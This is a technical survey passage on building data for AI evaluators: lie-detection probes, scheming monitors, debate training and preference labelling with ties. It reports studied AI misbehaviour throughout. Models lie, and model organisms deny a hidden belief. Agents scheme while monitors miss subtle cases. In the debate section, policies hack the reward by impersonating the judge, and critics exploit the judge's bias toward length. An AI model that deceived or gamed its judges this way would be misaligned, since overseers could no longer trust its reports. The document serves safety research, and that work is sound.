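Even when the policy writes its own bad examples, an instruction to lie may produce a different kind of lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told on instruction with lies it told in scenarios that gave it only a reason to deceive. The table shows the probes' average accuracy on honest and deceptive answers:

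| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 100% | 89% |
| Spontaneous lies | 98% | 93% |

The gap widened when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Probes trained on spontaneous lies recognised 93% and 77%, and did even better on instructed lies.

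Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can also detect the obvious ones. Alternatively, a probe trained on instructed lies may partly detect the instruction, a shortcut like the authorship clues that mislead reward models. The study covers only one model, and another language model wrote the scenarios.

Lies that a model has learned through training are harder still to detect. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 *model organisms*, models given a specific flaw so that researchers can study it. One, for example, always assumes that the user is female and writes its French translations accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Two existing detectors and a new probe had median accuracies between 81% and 85% when the original models were instructed to lie. On the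 model organisms, the existing detectors fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and the new probe fell to 65%.

A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 82%, but the test was biased in its favour. Cooney and colleagues had to find the true belief stated in that reasoning to make sure that the organisms were lying and not sincerely mistaken. They point out that verifying a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Any set of verified lies therefore contains only lies that some method can already detect, and a detector's score on that set is weak evidence of how well it detects other lies.

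### Harmless examples that look harmful

Synthetic examples also tend to be too easy to classify. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes conversations, it relied on particular words to signal which was which. They then had it invent varied situations before writing messages for each. They removed messages that a simple word-counting classifier could identify too easily, and those that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes. The second filter removed near-ties, as Meta did for Llama 3.

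The probe generalised well, with an average AUROC above 0.91 on conversations very unlike its training data. However, it still relied partly on individual words. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved the probe's performance. The synthetic data still helped when 256 such examples were available.

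*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* traces a similar weakness in deception probes to surface features of their training data. A language model chose the main patterns of variation in the activations that seemed to reflect deception in general. Probes restricted to these patterns closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data on an insider trading task, but only 25% on a sandbagging task. The training data evidently contained a more general signal that the ordinary probe failed to isolate.

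Developers can also weaken a shortcut by adding *hard negatives*, harmless examples that share the suspicious feature. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes an attempt to detect when a model complies with its training only because it thinks it is being watched. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the training examples. They included 75 pairs in which the model discusses the threat of training at length but keeps to its values, and 70 in which it complies for unrelated reasons, so talk of monitoring was not enough to predict the label.

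Kramár and colleagues used hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. Their chosen probe flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and 0.7% of ordinary requests, and they considered this acceptable. Because ordinary requests are so much more common, they gave false alarms on them 25 times the weight of false alarms on hard negatives when setting the probe's threshold. A monitor that reads all of a company's traffic can be useful even if it makes some mistakes on hard negatives, as long as it makes very few on other requests.

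Gaps in the training data caused larger errors. One type of probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. Training it on long prompts as well reduced this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts missed 3.0%, so a better design can sometimes make up for missing data.

### Learning from a handful of bad examples

When bad examples are scarce, a developer can train on an equal number of good ones or on all the good ones available. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the two approaches on spam and on dishonest answers. They gave each probe between 1 and 150 bad examples, with either the same number of good ones or a larger fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For most of their probe types, they weighted the training loss so that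 both classes counted equally.

With 1 to 10 bad examples, the additional good examples raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 bad examples, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007.

A simple calculation suggests why the extra examples help, and why their value is limited. Suppose a probe compares the average activations of bad and good examples. With n₁ bad and n₂ good examples, random error in the difference has a variance proportional to

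1/n₁ + 1/n₂

With five bad examples and five good ones, this comes to 0.4. With 5 bad examples and 1,750 good ones, it is 0.2006, almost the same as with ten of each. In this model, an unlimited supply of good examples helps about as much as doubling the number of bad ones. Once there are 50 or more bad examples, the error is small, so halving it makes little difference.

The extra examples can also make the probe too specific to one kind of normal behaviour. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, those trained with many non-spam examples caught less spam at a 1% false-alarm rate than those trained with fewer.

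Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam based on the few real examples. For the best probes, doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. The researchers also read the synthetic messages and found that some were very similar to one another.

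Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a language model. They also kept only emails that the model classified correctly, so the probe was never tested on emails the model had misclassified. A handful of examples may not be enough to train a probe for subtler misbehaviour.

### How coverage determines the amount of data

Checkervarty measured how many synthetic examples a probe needs to recognise three things: high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each task had four to six test sets, one for each kind of conversation. For instruction following, each test set covered a different failure, such as refusing without a reason or contradicting a supplied document. Four language models wrote the training data, and the main results are for probes on Gemma-3-27B.

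Checkervarty estimated how many examples a probe needed to reach half of its eventual improvement on each task. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. But when the training examples were of the same kind as the test set, the median was between 7 and 11 for all three, so no task was much harder to learn than the others within one kind of conversation.

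The tasks differed in how well examples of one kind prepared a probe for the others. The next table uses real conversations instead of synthetic ones, and each figure is the median over a task's test sets:

| Task | Kinds of conversation | AUROC on other kinds | Share of improvement without examples of the tested kind | Mixed examples needed to replace one of the tested kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
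| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.87 | 95% | 1.5 |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.75 | 76% | 2.5 |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.59 | 51% | 4.7 |

If one kind prepares a probe perfectly for all the others, a mixed example is as good as one of the tested kind. If it doesn't help at all, only one example in K is useful, where K is the number of kinds. Checkervarty draws a straight line between these extremes, where T is the AUROC on other kinds:

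mixed examples needed = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For the three tasks in the table, the formula gives 1.8, 2.5 and 5.1, close to the measured values. It is within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 individual test sets. Before seeing any real traffic, a developer can therefore generate a small labelled set, train a probe on each kind, test it on the others, and estimate how much more data to generate.

"Difficulty" in Checkervarty's title means the number of examples needed for a single kind, so the study doesn't test near-ties. It supports the idea that evaluators need coverage, but shows that the benefit depends on the task. It also shows a limit to synthetic data. Probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 with real examples of the tested kind, but levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 with synthetic ones, and generating more of the same didn't close the gap.

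### When a filter and a monitor miss the same cases

Agents use software tools over many steps, so a monitor for them needs whole records of their work, called trajectories. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for scheming, which is when an agent secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. The researchers developed it using 2,000 synthetic trajectories, half of which contained scheming. A single model wrote some of the trajectories in full. For the rest, one model played the agent and another simulated the software's replies. They tested the monitor on 7,500 trajectories of agents working in real software environments, where automated checks confirmed whether a harmful task had succeeded.

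Storf and colleagues wanted the synthetic data to be diverse, realistic, correctly labelled and difficult, but these aims conflict. Real software environments are realistic but expensive to build in great variety, and difficult examples are harder to label with confidence. To balance difficulty against correct labels, they aimed for behaviour that is clearly wrong but well hidden. Such a trajectory looks much like an innocent one but has a clear label, so a monitor gets the benefit of a near-tie without the label noise.

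Generated trajectories don't always turn out as intended, so someone has to filter them. A filter that looks for scheming does nearly the same job as the monitor and is likely to miss the same cases. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scheming trajectories are subtle, and the filter recognises only 40 of them but all of the other 800. It discards the remaining 160, leaving 840. A monitor that misses the same 160 will catch all 840 and appear perfect, although it would have caught only 84% of the original 1,000.

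This resembles the problem of an evaluator that shares its policy's errors, except that here the missed cases also disappear from the data. Storf and colleagues address it by giving the filter information that the monitor doesn't get, including the agent's instructions. The filter then only has to check whether the agent carried out a known plan. Similarly, a developer who plants errors for a critic to find already knows what the errors are.

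The test set also has a selection effect. Of the trajectories in which the agent was given a harmful task, Storf and colleagues excluded all those in which it didn't complete the task, about 49%. This made the labels reliable, but the results don't show how well the monitors detect failed or abandoned attempts.

The monitors were prompted language models, so developing them mostly meant finding a good prompt. The ranking of candidate prompts settled after about 1,000 trajectories. Choosing the best combination from 15 prompts and three language models gave scores of 0.853 and 0.866 with the two kinds of synthetic data, where guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect score is 1. Refining the prompts further mostly didn't help, and sometimes fitted them to quirks of the synthetic data. Developing a monitor on 1,000 trajectories from the test environments gave 0.81, so unrealistic data can't fully explain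 the plateau.

The general reason to keep a monitor's data and scores out of the policy's training is to keep the monitor independent. A policy optimised to score well on a monitor may do so without behaving better, and a good score would then be weak evidence of good behaviour.

### Boundary pairs

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly test training on closely matched examples. Their monitors decide whether an image breaks a set of moderation rules, which vary between services. For example, a medical site may allow nudity that a family site has to block. A *boundary pair* is one image with two sets of rules, one that blocks the image and one that permits it.

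Song and colleagues first trained the monitors on 3,000 individually labelled examples, then on 3,816 examples from boundary pairs. The second stage added a loss that compares the two halves of each pair:

pair loss = max(0, m − (score for blocking under the strict rules − score for blocking under the permissive rules))

The loss is zero once the first score exceeds the second by the margin m. Anything in the image that raises both scores equally cancels out, so the monitor can reduce this loss only by responding to the rules. The results below are F1 scores, averaged over familiar and new rules. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct.

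| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.8 | 72.9 |
| Boundary pairs without the pair loss | 56.1 | 59.2 |
| Boundary pairs with the pair loss | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Training on closely matched examples without the pair loss made both monitors considerably worse than they were after the first stage. With the pair loss, the same training improved the larger monitor clearly and the smaller one slightly. Reward models and DPO already compare the two responses in a pair, but ordinary probes and classifiers learn from one example at a time, so a developer who adds near-identical examples to their training data may also need to change the loss.

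For the larger monitor, the second stage raised the share of rule changes it handled correctly from 57.5% to 70.4% for new rules, but lowered it from 83.1% to 73.8% for familiar ones.

The two halves of a boundary pair look almost the same, but software derives each label from written rules and a list of what the image contains. This makes the labels far more reliable than those for near-ties in preference data, where a person might choose between two equally good summaries. The experiment supports training on similar examples whose correct labels are clear. Song and colleagues didn't try the pair loss on less closely matched examples, such as two different images under the same rules, so it is unknown how much of the gain depends on the close match.

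## Debate, where one model argues and another judges

In debate, a method that dates from 2018, two models argue about an answer and a judge, which may be a person or a weaker model, decides which side is right. The models write most of the training examples themselves, whereas a monitor's developers have to collect or build the examples it learns from. Supporters of debate hope that a judge who would miss a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

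In the simplest version, a generator answers a question and a critic argues that the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator when the judge accepts the answer and the critic when its argument leads the judge to reject it. The developer supplies only the questions. Both models train on each new answer, so the critic's data keep up with the generator's changing mistakes. The developer decides separately whether to leave the judge frozen, guide it with a prompt or train it on transcripts of earlier debates.

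### Google DeepMind's experiment

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a language model's verdicts supply the reward.) The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model that solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it, after which a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one.

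One policy played both generator and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The judge voted eight times on whether the generator's final answer was correct. If six votes accepted it, the generator's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Roughly half of each training batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained it to criticise its own solutions to problems from the same set. The team used the true answers only to measure the results.

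| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers, but this is a gain of only 2.1 points, and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas without one it fell while the judge's reward kept rising, the over-optimisation already familiar from reward models. This stability matters more than the 2.1 points because, on tasks with no known answers, a developer can't see when to stop training.

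The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch improved the generator's solutions. This slower training may explain part of the delay in the decline, but it doesn't readily explain the higher peak.

### How the team measured the judge's reliability

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

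TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

If 75 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that accepts 70 of these and 5 of the wrong ones is 90% accurate and has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.73. If it later accepts 74 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 79%, but its MCC drops to 0.34. The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers.

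The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) fell steadily without a critic but held up for much longer with one. The transcripts show some of what went wrong. A generator with no critic learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

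Tricks like these work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, rewards from the judge still carried over to new problems much better than rewards for true answers did. They conclude that skill at fooling a judge generalises more easily than skill at mathematics. Giving the policy and its judge different problems would therefore do little to prevent this kind of exploitation.

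In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debating prompts either to persuade a judge or to help it find the truth. The persuasive prompts had smaller gaps between training and test performance, which the researchers attribute to more transferable reasoning. The result above complicates that explanation, because a small gap may also mean that a persuasive trick transfers well. However, the persuasive prompts at least matched the others on test accuracy.

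### Why the critiques needed word limits

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The critic has a built-in advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution it sees, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

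Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced with a penalty, kept the game balanced, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Even under these limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. The default prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but this ultimately made no difference because the critic received a higher reward when the judge rejected them.

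Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate this because they keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. A developer could not reuse that critic as an honest evaluator.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), the critic dominated the debate more completely. The debaters used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In debates with a rebuttal, the critic learned to call a solution correct at first and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the generator's accuracy kept rising. Training against a harsh judge can still improve the generator, provided the judge rejects wrong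 solutions more often than correct ones and so leaves some variation in the reward. The published curves come from one random seed.

### When critics learned from true labels

The critic's reward in the DeepMind study levelled off early, so the team tested whether the policy could do better with true labels. They used a fixed set of solutions from Gemini 2.5 Flash and trained only the critic. One version rewarded the critic for correctly classifying each solution as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. The other rewarded it when the frozen judge reached the right verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones, and this reward rose only slowly.

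The policy could evidently recognise many errors but had trouble getting the judge to act on them. Critics trained outside debate can similarly reach a correct verdict without producing a useful critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may rarely change its initial view. In either case, a judge that responds to good arguments would help more than additional labels for the critic.

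### One model in two roles

The generator and critic shared weights and trained on the same problems. The team acknowledges that the two roles may interfere with each other, and that separate weights would double the memory needed. They did not compare shared data with separate datasets, so the result can't show which is better. Practice at finding errors might improve the policy's solutions, much as judging data improved the image model that Wang and colleagues trained. But a critic with the generator's weights may also miss the same errors. It will still object to the solution because it is rewarded for objecting, but it may object to the wrong step.

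Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training at all. Preliminary DeepMind runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without one, and the team concluded that the critic must learn alongside the model being trained. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated debate training by selecting among outputs instead of changing weights. For each of 28 questions in coding, logic and formal proof, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The researchers then picked the solutions that a weaker judge rated highest after reading a critique. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference.

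These findings may both be right. Selecting among ready-made solutions can't teach a generator a trick that works on every question, but reinforcement learning can, and a frozen critic can't adapt to that trick. Gould and colleagues note that their method doesn't capture learning across questions and is too imprecise to detect small benefits from a better critic.

### When a critique improves the verdict

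A critique is useful only if the judge learns something from it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a model defends its own answer without an opponent. They did no training, and measured how well judges classified answers to coding problems and visual logic puzzles as correct or incorrect. The gains below are in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it did its own checking.

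| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
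| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped only where the critic classified answers better than the judge did when shown only the answer. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Since both problems occurred together, it is impossible to tell from five pairings which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same team that adds a maths task, describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

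Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and rebuttals added nothing. DeepMind's experiment suggests that rebuttals may matter more during training, at least with a poor judge. When Kenton and colleagues prevented the judge from reasoning privately and limited it to fewer than 50 words, letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge more reliable. The policy was then nearly as accurate as it was with the normal judge and a critic alone.

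People may use debates differently than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over claims about little-known technologies. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it.

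That rise is less impressive than it looks because, with two options, people who start below 50% would improve just by becoming unsure and guessing. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to distinguish 57.6% from chance. A separate group that read debates before a discussion also improved, from 52.0% to 63.0%, but the change wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

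The models' results were also more mixed than the title implies. Without any planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a system prompt gave half of the judges a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but didn't improve Claude Sonnet 4's. A model that keeps a planted belief may just be following its instructions, so planting beliefs imitates human stubbornness imperfectly.

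### Judges trained on transcripts

Earlier experiments did train the judge. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), a debater based on Claude 2 argued for both answers to each question about a story that the judge couldn't read. The judge learned to predict the correct answer from these arguments while the debater was still training on the same 1,586 questions. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%. So the first judge had learned something about reading arguments, not just the answers to particular questions.

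In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead fine-tuned the judge once and then froze it. An untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the right answer. The team fine-tuned this judge on human verdicts from two earlier collections of debates and consultancies. The debaters first learned to imitate speeches from the same two collections, then trained against the judge with a variant of DPO.

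The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, even though the judge never trained on their transcripts. Its accuracy did not show this trend with consultants. The debaters' skills also transferred to an untrained GPT-4o judge far better than the consultants' did, so the debaters had probably learned fewer tricks specific to one judge. But two rounds of DPO apply only mild optimization pressure compared with DeepMind's reinforcement learning.

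Training a judge on its own debaters' transcripts creates another problem if both learn from the same examples. The debaters may partly repeat memorised arguments, so the judge trains on debates unlike those it will see later. In *Beyond Risk Cues*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in a system that detects online scam videos. They split the training videos in half, trained a debater on each half, and had each debater write debates about the videos it hadn't seen. The judge learned from these debates, from debates written by a stronger model, and from some videos with no debate. This method, called *cross-fitting*, lets every labelled video train both a debater and the judge, but it requires some extra debater training.

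### What a judge would need to see

The failures of frozen judges suggest that a judge's training data should include correct answers attacked by emphatic but empty critiques, since critics learn to write these. It also needs wrong answers with sound critiques, or the judge could learn to ignore critics. Both kinds of example should come from the current debaters where possible. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained on other debaters' transcripts initially sided with their own consultants only 36% of the time, perhaps because the writing was unfamiliar or weaker.

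The labels should come from known answers, because people's verdicts on debates are often wrong. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time, or 75.0% when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, which they did for only 28% of verdicts. A judge for tasks without known answers would have to learn from tasks that have them. Radhakrishnan proposes a test of debate that would show how well such learning carries over. Researchers would train the judge on several tasks with known answers, freeze it while the debaters learn a new task, and check its verdicts against that task's known answers.

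Nobody has run the same debate training with several judges that differ only in their training data. Such an experiment could compare a judge that gets no further training, a judge trained on other models' debates, and two judges trained on the current debaters' transcripts. One of those two would use transcripts from the problems the debaters train on, and the other would use transcripts from different problems. Competition maths would suit the experiment because its problems have known answers, which could be used to label the judges' training data and, on held-out problems, to measure the judges' reliability and the generator's accuracy.

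## Making one dataset serve both

A developer with a single labelling budget must decide which pairs to label and which model should learn from each. Reliable labels cost far more for close pairs than for clear contrasts, so the mix of pairs largely determines how many reliable labels the budget buys.

### What a near-tie costs

An annotator who compares the two good summaries of a news article picks the better one 55% of the time. To get a more reliable label, a developer can ask n annotators and take the majority verdict, which is right with a probability of about

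Φ((p − 0.5) × √n / √(p(1 − p)))

Here p is the chance that one annotator is right, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next table shows how many labels it takes for the majority to be right at least 80% of the time. For small n, the figures come from exact counts instead of the formula.

| Chance that one label is right | Labels needed per pair | Pairs that 60,000 labels would settle |
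|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 70 | about 850 |
| 62% | 11 | about 5,450 |
| 79% | 3 | 20,000 |
| 88% | 1 | 60,000 |

A developer can save some labels by stopping work on a pair as soon as one response leads by seven votes. On the closest pairs this takes about 42 labels on average, so the developer can still settle only about 1,400 pairs. Extra votes can't correct a bias that the annotators share.

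Training rarely requires enough labels to settle which response in a pair is better, however. Information adds up over labels, so an evaluator learns at least as much from one label on each of 70 different near-ties as from 70 labels on a single near-tie, and the different pairs cover a wider range of cases. Repeated labels are more useful in a test set, where a wrong label counts against an evaluator that was right.

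### Large expected gaps from many sources

The simplest way to serve both models is to label pairs that probably have a clear winner and to draw the responses from a varied pool of models, as the DRTS and DeltaUCB rules do. These rules reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't save computing. In experiments by Melikidze and colleagues, generating all the candidate responses took about as much computing as scoring them with a judge. They suggest that future systems should choose which models to ask before generating anything.

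A larger pool also makes it easier to pair responses whose scores are too far apart. When Xiao and colleagues sampled 400 responses per prompt from the policy and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, the trained policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 42.01%. The win rate was 49.09% when they kept the same chosen response but used a rejected one that scored two standard deviations below the mean. Pairing the best and worst of only five samples also did better, at 45.23%.

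Training a policy on preference pairs from several models can make it less safe than training it on its own responses. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 10,000 safety prompts, varying the source of the paired responses. They then gave each policy 100 harmful requests and counted how often GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harmfulness rating. Policies did best when both responses were their own and a reward model had picked the best and worst. Pairs picked from a pool of models gave worse results, and the worst results came from pairs with a stronger model's response as the chosen one and the policy's own as the rejected one.

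When GPT-4o's responses were used as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The policy had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. All the recipes scored about the same on five general benchmarks, but those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense, which preference training may hardly affect.

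For safety prompts, the policy needs pairs of its own responses in which one is clearly safer than the other. DPO made Llama 3 less safe when most pairs of its own responses consisted of two refusals. The evaluator can learn from the policy's pairs and from the wider pool.

### Routing pairs by margin

If a dataset already contains many near-ties, a developer can keep them all for the evaluator and change how the policy uses them. *TraceForge* divides a policy's outputs between two models, but a developer can also divide pairs between two training methods for the same policy. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call their version MixDPO. It has three steps:

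1. Sort the pairs by the difference between the ratings that a language model gave the two responses.
2. Train the policy with DPO on pairs whose ratings differ by at least 0.5, starting with the widest gaps.
3. Fine-tune the policy to imitate the chosen responses in the remaining pairs, and ignore the rejected ones.

For a chosen response of T tokens, the loss in the last step is

−(1/T) × sum over tokens of log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

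This loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response, so it avoids likelihood displacement.

Pang and colleagues first tested whether difficulty matters on UltraFeedback. They split the dataset into three levels of difficulty, sampled 5,000 pairs from each and trained Llama-3-8B on each sample with ordinary DPO. Both the length-controlled and the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily from the easiest pairs to the hardest. The hardest pairs also produced the slowest learning and the smallest implicit margins. In a separate test on 2,000 pairs with identical ratings, it made little difference whether both responses were good or both were bad. Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 2.68% with good pairs and to 2.88% with bad ones.

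The next table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B trained on the full dataset. Gao and colleagues proposed the method that drops hard pairs.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73% | 10.19% | 3.9% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% |
| DPO without the hard pairs | 8.85% | 30.43% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, threshold 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% |
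| MixDPO, threshold 1.0 | 6.48% | 25.47% | – |
| MixDPO, threshold 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% | – |
| Imitation of all chosen responses | 0.27% | 1.74% | – |

MixDPO was clearly ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but behind it on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, it was ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and about level on Arena-Hard. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Pang and colleagues tuned the learning rate for MixDPO, while most of the competing policies were existing releases with their own settings. A better-controlled test compared the DPO stage alone with the same stage followed by imitation. Adding imitation raised the length-controlled win rate but not the raw one, which suggests that part of the benefit came from shorter answers.

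The method is also sensitive to the threshold. At 0.5, the method sends 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs to imitation. The ratings seem to come in half-point steps, so these are probably pairs with equal ratings, in which the "chosen" label means almost nothing. DPO would treat that label as a real preference, but imitation only requires the response to be reasonably good. At 1.5, half the dataset goes to imitation, and the policy loses the contrasts it was learning the most from.

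Errors in the ratings do similar damage. Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so DPO received the near-ties, and the length-controlled win rate fell to 8.72%, slightly below ordinary DPO. Replacing the ratings with a reward model's scores lowered the win rate to 7.05%, although such scores worked well with a different starting model. Routing by gap alone would also make the policy imitate one of two equally poor summaries, so a developer should require a minimum quality as well.

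Pang and colleagues trained only policies, so their results don't test whether an evaluator should be given every pair. Lin and colleagues got better policies when they left the close pairs out of their reward models' training data. The case for giving an evaluator every pair therefore depends on the near-ties involving a real trade-off and on annotators not having to invent a winner.

### Labelling ties as ties

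Developers usually discard ties. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) still removes pairs with equal scores before training reward models. Developers could instead let annotators call a tie and use a model of preferences that gives ties a probability. Statisticians proposed two such extensions of the Bradley-Terry model decades ago, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) built both into DPO.

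Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge calls a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

P(A preferred) = σ(d − log ν)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) × σ(d − log ν) × σ(−d − log ν)

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν × exp(−d/2))

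P(tie) = 2ν × exp(−d/2) × P(A preferred)

In both, ν controls how common ties are. Chen and colleagues set it to 3 for Rao-Kupper and 1 for Davidson, so that equally good responses tie half the time. For the news summaries, the models predict:

| Pair | Model | Better one wins | Tie | Worse one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good summaries (gap 0.2) | Rao-Kupper | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| Two good summaries (gap 0.2) | Davidson | 28% | 50% | 23% |
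| Good summary and wrong article (gap 2.0) | Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| Good summary and wrong article (gap 2.0) | Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

To train a policy, Chen and colleagues replace d with the implicit margin and maximise the probability of the recorded outcome, whether a win or a tie. Training on a tie moves the margin towards zero. If the policy favours one of two tied responses by a margin of 2, the Rao-Kupper version pushes the margin down with a weight of 0.67. If the same pair were labelled as a win for the favoured response, ordinary DPO would push the margin further up with a weight of 0.12.

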